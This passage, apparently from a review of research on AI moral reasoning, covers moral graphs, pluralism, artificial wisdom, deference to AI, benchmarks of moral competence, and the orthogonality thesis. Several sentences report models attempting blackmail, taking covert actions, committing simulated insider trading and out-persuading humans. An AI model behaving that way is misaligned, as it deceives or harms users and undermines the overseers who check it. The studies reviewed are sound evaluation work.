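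The researchers tried the method on 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One was about a Christian girl considering an abortion, another about a parent whose 10-year-old refuses to do his homework, and the third about what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4 interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider, and if they offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made themselves. It then summarised each person's value on a card, which they could edit. According to one card, the chatbot should look for people in the girl's life with more wisdom and experience.

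GPT-4 then wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The typical participant spent 15 minutes on the process.

The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values. It passes support from each value to those judged wiser. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D gains from both judgements. This can reveal expertise that a direct vote would miss. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often, rose in the PageRank order as more people's judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

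Of the participants asked, 89.1% felt well represented by the process. After seeing one value that others considered wiser than theirs and one that others considered less wise, 89% thought their own had been placed fairly. The graph contained only one small cycle. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison exercises on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's statements, and their method scored higher on every relevant survey question.

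The lack of cycles is limited evidence that the judgements are consistent, because the graph connects at most 100 of the 3,570 possible pairs of its 85 values, leaving few chances for a contradiction to appear. GPT-4 also chose which values to compare and was told to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Readers might have approved of a well-written story about the opposite change. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants the reversed story. If majorities approved of both directions, the judgements would depend more on how GPT-4 wrote the stories than on anyone's wisdom.

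Participants were also as willing to apply values from the other questions (38.3%) as values from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are too general to distinguish a question about abortion from one about an argument over homework. The researchers had also selected cards that resembled each participant's own value, which would make the two figures more alike.

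The method also needs a value that both sides can accept as wiser, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that some disputes are simply about who wins. For those disputes, they suggest either separate models for different people or voting, but voting brings back Condorcet's paradox.

Until this question is settled, a developer can publish whose views it counted and how it measured and combined them. It can recruit people to speak for those who do not use the product, such as older people whose families have pressed them to move. It can also repeat the calculation under several defensible rules. Policies A, B and C each win under some rule, so the company should admit that it chose between them. A fourth policy, helping the daughter to sell without her mother's knowledge, might come last in all three rankings, in which case no sensible rule would select it.

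### Are there correct answers to build towards?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. The best evidence for this is how people change their minds. Those who stopped defending slavery thought that they, or their parents, had been wrong all along, not that slavery had been acceptable until opinion shifted. For a realist, surveys and moral graphs provide evidence about what is right, and a machine might in principle understand ethics better than the people who built it. But there is no agreed way to check whether it does. If a model reached a conclusion that almost everyone rejects, its developers could not tell from the conclusion alone whether the model had discovered a moral truth or was faulty.

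Some computer scientists avoid the problem by treating people's preferences as the standard. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, attributes this view to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, for whom the right action is the one that best satisfies human preferences overall. Tasioulas objects that feeding Christians to lions would then be right if enough bloodthirsty Romans wanted it. Preferences may also come from prejudice, false information or having grown used to unfair treatment. For example, a mother who has spent her life giving way to others may say that she doesn't mind where she lives. Philosophers have modified the theory to discount such preferences, but deciding which ones to discount requires a moral judgement.

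Tasioulas offers a pluralist alternative, in which well-being includes achievement, understanding, friendship and play, and morality includes justice, fairness, charity and the common good. He thinks these values are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks every combination of them. Some choices are still better than others. For example, teaching may suit a person better than surgery, even if no single career is best for her.

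A standard argument for incommensurability uses a small improvement to one of two options. Suppose someone finds teaching neither better nor worse for her than journalism. If the two were equal, an extra £100 a year for journalists should make journalism the better choice. Usually she still doesn't find journalism better, so the careers were not equal. However, the argument does not rule out that she is merely unsure which career is better.

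Whether pluralists are right affects how developers should train models. Developers usually reward a model for getting as close as possible to the best answer. If several answers are acceptable and none is best, this teaches the model a distinction that does not exist, and developers should instead reward every acceptable answer equally and penalise only those outside the range. The same reasoning applies to judges. Researchers who want to use algorithms to remove "noise", the unwanted variation between judges, sometimes treat a bail decision as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. Tasioulas points out that judges also consider how serious the charge is and who depends on the accused, so some of the variation may be reasonable disagreement. He accepts the drawback that two people in the same position may receive different treatment.

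Tasioulas also thinks ethics is about more than outcomes. A patient may not care whether a person or a machine diagnoses her cancer, provided the diagnosis is correct, but a defendant has reason to want a human judge, who belongs to the same community and has to answer for the sentence. He adds that living well requires taking part in one's own life. If a government made people content by putting a drug in the water supply, they would still lack something important. On this view, even an excellent decision about the mother's home would be worse for her if she had no part in making it.

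Proceduralists do not try to say which moral claims are true. They follow Rawls, who argued that reasonable people will always disagree about moral truth and that political principles should therefore not depend on it. Iason Gabriel has applied similar reasoning to AI, where the task would be to find principles that people can accept from their different points of view. Tasioulas replies that the duty to respect reasonable disagreement is itself a moral claim, so proceduralists have to take a position on moral truth. That seems correct, but they would need to defend only one moral claim, that people are owed principles they can accept, and could leave many others unsettled.

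In their work on moral graphs, Klingefjord and colleagues say that people can recognise a step from one value to a wiser one without knowing what ultimately makes anything right. A parent who stops demanding obedience and starts asking what her son finds hard may see that she has learned something. But a cult recruit may describe his conversion in the same terms. Telling the two cases apart requires a standard other than how the change seems to the person who made it.

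Developers can make progress without choosing between these views, because the views agree on many cases. Tricking the mother into signing a contract is wrong on almost any theory a realist might defend, it falls outside any range a pluralist would accept, and the mother could not reasonably accept a principle that allowed it. Test questions of that kind can have a fixed answer. But if the family is choosing between a carer at home and a flat near the daughter, and the mother would be content with either, a test should accept both and mark the assistant on whether it got the facts right.

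### Can a machine be wise or moral at all?

A machine could give acceptable answers and still not be wise. The philosopher Cheng-hung Tsai, who thinks that artificial wisdom is possible in principle, sets out an argument against it so that he can answer it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To be truly wise in some area of life, an agent must be able to deliberate about the ultimate goal of that area.
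2. Intelligent agents cannot deliberate about such goals.
3. So intelligent agents cannot be truly wise.
4. Any artificially wise system would basically be an intelligent agent.
5. So no artificially wise system could be truly wise.

"Intelligent agent" is used here as a technical term for a system that selects means to a goal. A medical system of this kind could work out how to keep a dying man alive for another month, but it could not consider whether that is the purpose of medicine.

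The conclusion follows from the premises only if "intelligent agent" has the same meaning throughout. If it means a system that can only pursue a fixed goal, the second premise is true by definition, but the fourth is doubtful, because someone building a wise machine would presumably try to build one that can do more. If it means any system that acts intelligently, the fourth premise is plausible, but the second needs evidence, because people are intelligent agents and they deliberate about goals.

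An agent can also deliberate about a goal it already has, because many goals are vague until somebody works out what they require in a particular case. A doctor who wants to help her patient may decide that, for this man, help means going home with enough morphine and seeing his grandchildren. She has reasoned about the goal as well as the means to it. A machine that started with the same vague goal could, at least in principle, do the same.

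On Kristjánsson and colleagues' reading of Aristotle, people get their starting goals from their upbringing, not by choice, and revise them later. Aristotle also remarks that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. If the first premise required wise agents to choose their goals without relying on any earlier ones, no human would be wise. So a sceptic cannot rule out a wise machine just because it still serves a goal that its makers gave it.

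Other critics argue that moral agency requires feeling. A man who feels nothing for a grieving friend may say all the right things to comfort her, but few would call him kind, because her grief does not matter to him. Perhaps nothing can matter to a machine that has no experiences. Responsibility raises a similar difficulty. People who do wrong can feel guilt and make amends, and Tasioulas doubts that anyone can hold a machine judge accountable as they could a human judge. These critics can accept that a machine is an ethical agent in one of Moor's weaker senses, but not that it is a full one.

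Functionalists answer that a mental state is defined by what it does, regardless of what the thing that has it is made of. On this view, being concerned for the mother means noticing what affects her and giving it weight, even when that is inconvenient, and changing course on learning that one has hurt her. A machine that did all this reliably would count as concerned for her. The view's great advantage is that people already judge one another's concern this way, since nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. Its weakness is that it may leave out feeling, which critics consider essential. A functionalist can reply that feeling is also a matter of function, but that is one of the most disputed claims in philosophy.

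Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) offer a more limited reply in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They argue that observable performance may justify describing a system as if it had goals or memory, but that intentions, consciousness, understanding and moral competence each need separate evidence. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while its objectives still come from people. One could therefore accept that an assistant is good at finding morally relevant facts but deny that it deserves blame for missing them.

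The fluency of language models makes such evidence hard to judge. Even in the 1960s, users credited a simple chatbot named ELIZA with empathy. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind that comes from human-sounding text, and compare it with seeing faces in clouds. They do not claim that every such impression is false. But if an assistant writes "I'm worried about your mother", the sentence is poor evidence of concern even for a functionalist, because writing it is a tiny part of what concern does.

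Developers can test much of what functionalists mean by concern. They can check whether an assistant still mentions the mother when the daughter is irritated, when its instructions reward quick sales, and when it has no sign that anyone is checking. If it fails to mention her in any of these conditions, it lacks concern by the functionalist's standard. A model that passes every test is safer to use, whether or not it feels anything. Until philosophers settle the matter, a company can keep a named person responsible for harmful advice and avoid designing the assistant to imply feelings that nobody has shown it to have.

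### Should people defer to such a machine?

People defer to experts all the time, and a simple argument supports deferring to a machine that judges better than they do. Suppose an adviser is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, its user is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34% of questions, and the adviser will be right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. A user who insists on her own view whenever they differ will usually be wrong, and her mistakes may harm other people. If a good algorithm would sentence more fairly than judges do, for example, defendants are harmed when judges decide for themselves.

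The argument works only if the user knows the adviser's success rate. Users can learn a diagnostic program's success rate because biopsies and later illness show whether its diagnoses were right. Most moral advice can't be checked this way, and two recent findings don't provide a substitute.

The first concerns reputation. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate moral advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* advice column, The Ethicist. On average they rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This is good evidence that people may accept a model as a moral expert, but weak evidence that it is one, because the raters had no answer key either and may have responded to tone or style. Approval may also have swayed them, as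 it did the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

The second finding, from Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), is that AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters and were almost three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Neither result depends on the systems being right. Champion debaters win on whichever side they are given, and the size of a donation does not show whether the cause deserved it.

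Great persuasive skill can make a convincing argument less informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that an adviser arguing for it convinces 80% of listeners if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. A convinced listener can then be 80% sure that the claim is true. If the adviser instead convinces 90% when the claim is true and 80% when it is false, she can be only 53% sure, although the argument feels just as strong to her. Users should therefore want to know how well a model can argue for false conclusions before they trust its arguments.

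Deference might be unwise even if the machine were reliable. *Against Moral Deference* (2026), an article in a student journal, takes up a question from the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman about whether there would still be cause for worry if AI decisions became fairer than human ones. Eisikovits and Feldman think there would. They argue from Aristotle that people learn practical judgement by practising it, so a manager who lets software choose her staff will gradually become worse at judging people and may then be unable to tell when the software has gone wrong.

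This is a serious worry, but it does not justify every exercise of human judgement. A manager should not reject good candidates just to keep in practice. The argument is strongest when the decision is mainly about the person's own life, or when people can practise without harming anybody. A person who does the right thing only because a machine advised it also has little to go on when the situation changes. If the daughter asks her mother about the house because the assistant told her to, she may not think to ask about the furniture.

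One compromise is for people to reason as far as they can and also consider the machine's advice. Designers could build an assistant that asks for the user's own view before giving advice, then explains where its advice differs and which facts would change it. The assistant would have to give its real reasons, as *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* recommends, or the user would learn nothing from the comparison.

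Users can also defer to an assistant on some parts of a question and not others. An assistant could build a record on matters that people can check, such as how a sale would affect the mother's benefits, or how often people with her injuries fall again. If the record is good, the daughter has reason to trust the assistant's answers on those matters over her own guesses. The record would not show how much risk of a fall is worth taking to stay in a home one loves, and she should ask her mother about that.

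## How good is the moral reasoning of current models?

Recent studies have reached different conclusions about how well language models reason about moral questions, and some researchers have published evidence on both sides. Newer models may do better on some tests, but most of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks and in whose answers count as right.

### Acceptable answers and good reasons

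*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and eight co-authors, *Nature*, February 2026) argues that current tests fall short because most measure only moral performance. It calls for evidence of moral competence, which requires giving acceptable answers for the right reasons.

The difference matters most in cases that nobody has tested. UAB, a co-author's university, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants. Suppose such a model agrees with a hospital committee on 200 past cases. It could have done so by following either the patients' medical need or the length of the doctors' notes, which happened to be longer for sicker patients. If it followed medical need, it will probably agree on the next case too, but if it followed note length, it will fail at a hospital where doctors write briefly.

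Haas and colleagues name three obstacles to finding out why a model answers as it does. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model can reproduce the form of moral reasoning even if that reasoning did not determine its answer. The second is that moral decisions depend on many moral and non-moral considerations, whose relevance changes with the context. If a tester makes the mother in the house example ten years older, her risk of falling rises but her right to decide where she lives stays the same, so it is not obvious how much the advice should change. The third is pluralism. People around the world with different moral outlooks use the same model, so if it gives two users different verdicts, it may be adapting properly or it may be inconsistent.

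One proposal is to combine adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test is designed to expose imitation, and might use a case that resembles a familiar wrong but isn't one. For example, a daughter who signs the contract for her mother's house may look like a forger, but she isn't one if she has power of attorney and her mother asked her to sign. A confirmatory test is designed to find positive evidence of competence, and might remove the power of attorney to check that the model's verdict changes for that reason.

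### Noticing what matters

People who ask for advice rarely point out which facts are morally important. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find those facts among irrelevant ones. Their six models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old by the standards of autumn 2026. In 12 short cases, the models and a group of lay people listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a judgement and said what else they would want to know. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

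On cases from earlier publications, no model did worse than the lay group on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 12 unpublished cases. They removed morally loaded words, such as "steal" or "lie", from which a reader could tell what is at stake, and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the lay group at identifying relevant features. The other three models did not differ significantly from the lay group.

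The gap was moderate. The researchers converted the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer that scores β points above another wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). Claude scored 0.35 below the lay group, so raters would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. GPT-4o's lead of 0.33 on the published cases means that raters would prefer its answer 58% of the time.

The design also favoured people, because the researchers picked the best of several lay answers for each case but used each model's first answer. They also scored the models relative to the lay respondents, whom they recruited separately for the two sets of cases. A more able second group would have lowered every model's score even if the models had answered just as well.

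Professional philosophers answered the unpublished cases too, and raters did not prefer their answers to the lay group's. Either training in moral philosophy does not help people notice what matters, or lay raters cannot tell when it has helped. The raters did not agree very strongly. On average, 73% of those who compared the same two answers chose the more popular one, compared with about 64% expected if eight raters chose at random.

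Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, used no raters. They reasoned that a model that can identify the morally relevant features of a case should list the same ones with or without a morally irrelevant addition. They used GPT-5.4 to generate 1,000 cases covering concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty in personal, professional and wider social settings. They then added noise in the form of an unrelated story (sad, neutral or happy), irrelevant details, or someone else's conversation with a chatbot. Eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the relevant features of each version.

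To compare the lists, the researchers used a program that represents the meaning of a text as a series of numbers. They matched each feature with the most similar one in the other list and averaged the similarities. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. For answers to unrelated cases, they ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that noise left the moral content of the answers largely unchanged, although it significantly changed the number of features in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise.

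This is good evidence that recent models can keep track of a problem when a message contains irrelevant material, but an average can hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of the family's dispute. After the researchers add noise, nine still have close matches, at 0.87, but the tenth, that nobody has asked the mother, has disappeared. Its nearest match is only 0.61, yet the average is still 0.84. The researchers accept that changes in the number of features might reflect moral changes too fine for their measure to detect. They also point out that a model would look perfectly stable if it gave the same generic list every time.

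The two studies also made their cases difficult in different ways. The 2025 study removed morally loaded words from its cases, whereas the 2026 study selected cases whose wording pointed most clearly to a moral concern and then added irrelevant material. It is easier to find the word "betrayed" in a long message than to recognise a betrayal described without such words. Running the newer models on the 2025 cases would help show whether models have improved or the newer test is easier.

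### Covering what philosophers would say

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) judges models by expert standards on 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma has a rubric, typically with 10 to 30 criteria that a good analysis should meet, and another model decides whether an answer meets each one. Strong models usually score between 60% and 75%.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that these scores make models look worse than they are. (Lazar also co-wrote both of the studies on noticing relevant features.) A philosopher writing a rubric tries to list everything relevant, but someone answering a question selects the points their argument needs. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models do the philosophers' task and write rubrics for 100 of the cases. The table shows how much of the human rubrics the models covered, with criteria weighted by importance.

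| Model | Covered by its rubric | Covered by its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models can evidently list most of the considerations that philosophers raise. But two of the last four models, which are all very small, covered more of these considerations than Gemini 2.5 Pro when writing rubrics, though their ordinary answers were much worse. A long list of familiar concerns, such as honesty, autonomy and harm to others, will cover much of what a philosopher would write about almost any case, so high coverage is weak evidence that a model understands the particular case. It would help to know how much of one philosopher's rubric another philosopher would cover.

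Zhu and Lazar also looked for points that only the philosophers or only the models had made. They chose the 100 cases in which the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own, and compared the philosophers' rubrics with those of 11 models. On average, a model made about five points per case that the philosopher had not, and the philosopher made about two that the model had not. However, nearly 60% of the models' extra points concerned practical framing or the limits of one's knowledge, such as presenting both sides fairly or separating facts from assumptions. Without these two categories, the models made about 1.4 times as many extra points as the philosophers, down from 2.3 times. The philosophers more often mentioned general duties and effects on someone's career, while the models more often raised deception and dignity.

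They also argue that many of the human criteria are too specific. MoReBench's instructions require criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed new wording for those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Together, the two models rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

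GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped write a standard that Zhu and Lazar then used to score them, though it is fair to hold a benchmark to its own rule. A more general criterion can also lose what made the specific one useful. Nearly any answer about the house will consider the mother's wishes, but fewer will give the better advice, that the daughter ask her mother before writing to her brother. On the rewritten rubrics, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9%, so the revised test hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas, and accept that a model could write good rubrics and still fail where it has to work out for itself what matters.

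### Weighing one value against another

A model can list the right considerations and still weigh them erratically. The 2026 noise study took its unrelated stories from Shaw and colleagues. Zhu and Lazar report that Shaw and colleagues found that irrelevant emotional material could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' moral judgements are transitive, a basic requirement for weighing values. If a model judges injuring someone worse than betraying a friend, and betraying a friend worse than insulting a teacher, it should also judge injuring someone worse than insulting a teacher. Without transitivity, a model's judgements form a cycle, like the votes in Condorcet's paradox, and no ranking can represent them.

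The researchers showed five models brief descriptions of two wrongs and asked which was worse. The wrongs violated two different principles from a set of seven, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty, which gives 21 pairs. They used six groups of descriptions, from severe to mild, and presented every pair in both orders, so the five models produced 60 sets of 21 choices. For each choice, they recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first word, instead of collecting repeated answers.

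The choices the model favoured fitted a single ranking in 60% of the sets, but the model favoured that ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 13%. The researchers also tested whether the choices could come from a mixture of rankings, as they might if a model moved between several moral outlooks, and 22% of the sets passed. If a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, every ranking in the mixture must have A as worse than C, so to pass, the model must also always judge A worse than C. A model that did so only half the time would still fit a single ranking loosely but would not fit any mixture.

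The 60% is far above chance. Random choices in the 21 pairs would form a consistent ranking only about once in 400 sets. The models' choices clearly had structure, but moral values may not explain all of it. People had rated the violations of physical care as more severe than those of loyalty in every group, so part of a ranking could reflect how bad the particular examples were.

Reversing the order of presentation also changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. A ranking counted as changed even if one principle moved by a single place, but some changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, physical care went from the worst kind of violation to the second least bad. A model that tended to choose whichever description came first could produce an internally consistent ranking that nearly reversed when the order changed.

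Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. These rankings resembled the ones people usually give but matched none of the rankings from individual sets. An average score on a moral benchmark could similarly make a model appear to have settled values that it does not apply in any particular conversation.

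The researchers turned off written reasoning in this study because they needed the probability of the first word of each answer. The models in the 2026 noise study, by contrast, reasoned at length before they answered. Reasoning might make choices more consistent, but this experiment didn't test that.

### What models do when they act

An adviser can mention both sides of a dilemma, but an agent has to do one thing or the other. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models simulated jobs that each ended in a decision whether to take a particular action:

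- An environmental monitoring agent detects a leak at an industrial site. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval.
- A technical support agent can recommend a dearer plan to a confused elderly customer who has already refused an upgrade because of the cost.
- An agent at a financial company has instructions to direct customers to the online privacy policy, but a customer wants a direct answer about what happens to their data.

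The researchers regard both choices as defensible in each job, so they measured how consistently a model chose rather than which choice it made. They worded each case five ways, keeping the relevant facts the same, and raised the stakes in five steps, for example by increasing the price of the plan. In separate trials, they added facts that made one option better for everyone and acceptable to everyone in authority.

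Each model received four scores per job. Stability is high if the wording makes little difference. Monotonicity is high if the model's choices shift in only one direction as the stakes rise. Decisiveness is 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is how often the model takes the action, averaged over the five levels of stakes. It is 1 for a model that always or never acts and 0 for one that acts half the time. "Pareto viability" is 2c − 1, where c is how often the model picks the option that everybody prefers, in the trials that have one. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four. A model that always refused to act would score 1 on the first three measures, but it would pick the preferred option in only half of the trials that have one, so its Pareto viability and overall score would both be 0.

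| Model | Leak | Financial company | Technical support | Largest effect of wording (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 |
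| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 |

At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never took the action under one wording and almost always took it under another. A company that tested only one wording could have concluded that the agent was reliably cautious or reliably bold. Doing well in one job also did not predict doing well in another.

The models responded to moral stakes. Claude recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of trials when the extra cost was trivial and in 2% when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. Only 5 of the 27 monotonicity scores fell below 0.9. But Claude was rigid in the financial company case. It nearly always disclosed the details, even after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Claude picked the option everybody preferred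 in only about 72% of the trials that had one.

Libert and colleagues suggest that such agents are not yet the kind of thing that developers can align. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three scripted jobs with one decision each. The last column of the table gives the worst result among 15 combinations of job and stakes. Both options were defensible, so a model that rated them almost equally could change its choice for slight reasons, as a person might. Without a human comparison, nobody knows how steady an ordinary employee would be. In an earlier test of illegal insider trading, which is a clearer wrong, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every setting for output randomness, but DeepSeek V3.1's violation rate rose from 5.3% at the lowest setting to 53.3% at a moderate one.

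Three of these studies tested GPT-5.4, so its reasoning can be loosely compared with its actions. Its rubrics covered 88% of the philosophers' criteria, and noise hardly changed the content of the features it listed. Yet it had the lowest average score in the simulated jobs, at 0.53, and changes in wording shifted how often it acted by up to 97 percentage points. The studies used different cases, so they do not directly measure the gap between reasoning and action. They suggest that a model can identify the relevant considerations but still choose inconsistently, and that the age of the models cannot explain all of the disagreement between studies.

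Other evidence also suggests that a model's stated values are a poor guide to its judgements. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which Nunes and colleagues gave models a questionnaire about abstract moral values and a set of concrete wrongs to judge. The models were consistent within each test, but the values they endorsed conflicted with their judgements. Wasson and colleagues cite another study in which models' stated values did not predict their later judgements. However, both studies compared models' statements with other statements, not with their actions.

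Libert and colleagues cite research on agents that comes closer to testing how models act. In one study, models were more likely to attempt dangerous acts when their tools had harmless-sounding names. In another, calling an agent "the AI system" instead of using its name changed how often it attempted blackmail, and the effect was larger than that of removing the conflict in its goals. A model asked to justify its conduct would be unlikely to mention either influence.

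A direct test would ask a model what an agent ought to do in a case, then give it the same case as a job in which it is the agent, and count how often its actions matched its answers. None of the five main studies here did this. Kilov, Guyot and their co-authors accept that a model that can analyse cases in text may not be morally competent in practice. They still expect the ability to help, because developers could use it to train better judgement. There is limited support for this in the o3 experiment, where the model took covert actions much less often in tests after being trained to reason from a short text against deception.

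### Whose standard?

Kierans and colleagues divide the evaluation of moral reasoning into two problems. The moral value problem is to predict how a given group of people would judge a question. The moral norm problem is to apply a moral theory's principles to the relevant facts and reach a verdict that follows from them. A model can solve either without the other. Delphi, for example, predicted a crowd's verdicts without giving any reasons, while a model that applied an unpopular theory flawlessly would solve the moral norm problem but not the moral value problem.

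A concern for harm, for example, doesn't settle the question of the house. A utilitarian would add up the harm to the mother, daughter and brother. A follower of Kant would refuse to treat the mother merely as a means of raising money, whatever the total harm. A questionnaire can show that a model gives weight to harm, but not whether it can work out what either approach requires. Kierans and colleagues complain that researchers often use such questionnaires as if they measured both.

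The five main studies also differ in what they count as good reasoning.

| Study | What the model does | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues, 2025 | Analyses a case | The preferences of lay raters |
| Zhu and Lazar | Writes a rubric | Philosophers' criteria, some of which models rewrote |
| Kilov and colleagues, 2026 | Lists features with and without noise | Its own list without noise |
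| Wasson and colleagues | Picks the worse of two wrongs | The rules for a consistent ranking |
| Libert and colleagues | Takes or declines an action | Its own choices in equivalent cases, and any option that everybody prefers |

The standards in the last three rows mostly avoid taking sides in ethics, which is an advantage when people disagree about values. But a model with bad values could still meet them. For example, a model that always pushed expensive plans on confused customers, except when everyone involved objected, would do well in the technical support job.

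Lay raters' preferences belong to the value problem, as do the favourable ratings that Dillion and colleagues found for GPT-4o's moral advice. The philosophers' criteria come closest to the norm problem, since some of them concern how a consideration bears on the decision. But Zhu and Lazar say that rubric scores cannot show whether a recommendation follows from the argument. Kierans and colleagues add that MoReBench adjusts its scores for length, which may reward a short answer that mentions each point without using it. They also report that *Beyond Verdicts*, a review of earlier tests of moral competence by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, found that even tests that examine a model's justifications seldom assess whether the reasoning supports the decision.

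Kierans and colleagues want experts to write down what each major moral theory requires, so that researchers can check whether a model has applied it correctly. But this would not show which theory an adviser should use when the theories conflict, which is often what makes a family's decision hard. Professional rules may be a better place to start, such as the rules social workers follow about when an older person's consent to a move is valid. Experienced staff could give a model an untidy case file and mark whether it found the relevant facts, applied the right rule and reached a decision that followed from them. They could then put the same model in charge of the case and see whether it stopped the move when consent was missing.

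## Do wisdom and ethics come with general intelligence?

If a model lists the right considerations but then chooses inconsistently, its developer could train it to judge better or wait for a more capable model. Waiting makes sense only if social wisdom and ethics tend to come with general intelligence. A well-known philosophical argument shows that they don't have to. Researchers have begun to study whether they do in practice, by comparing models of different ability and by retraining single models.

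### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and by a final goal he means one that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a superintelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on one island.

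Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a complicated goal in memory, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent agent might not discover what is right and want to do it. If Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, knowing what is right would not be enough to make the agent want to do it. But even if Hume was wrong, the agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. That preference may be irrational, but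 he could still be extremely good at arranging his life around it.

This reply works partly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. Someone who thinks intelligence includes responding to good reasons could reject the thesis and still agree with Bostrom about how every actual machine will behave.

The thesis is also only about whether high intelligence and bad goals can occur together, not how often they will. Tall, thin people exist, for example, even though height and weight are related. Bostrom himself points out that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later changes could corrupt them. A language model is not a copy of a brain, but it could inherit something of people's motives from the writing it learns from. When it learns what frightens an old woman about leaving her home, it often learns from writers who treat her fear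 as important. But the same body of text also includes the methods of people who cheat old women out of their homes.

### A layer that can question a goal

*Architectural Wisdom*, by Edward Chang, uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that developers must build wisdom separately from intelligence. Chang rejects the "intelligence-completeness thesis", his name for the view that wisdom is only more and better-informed intelligence.

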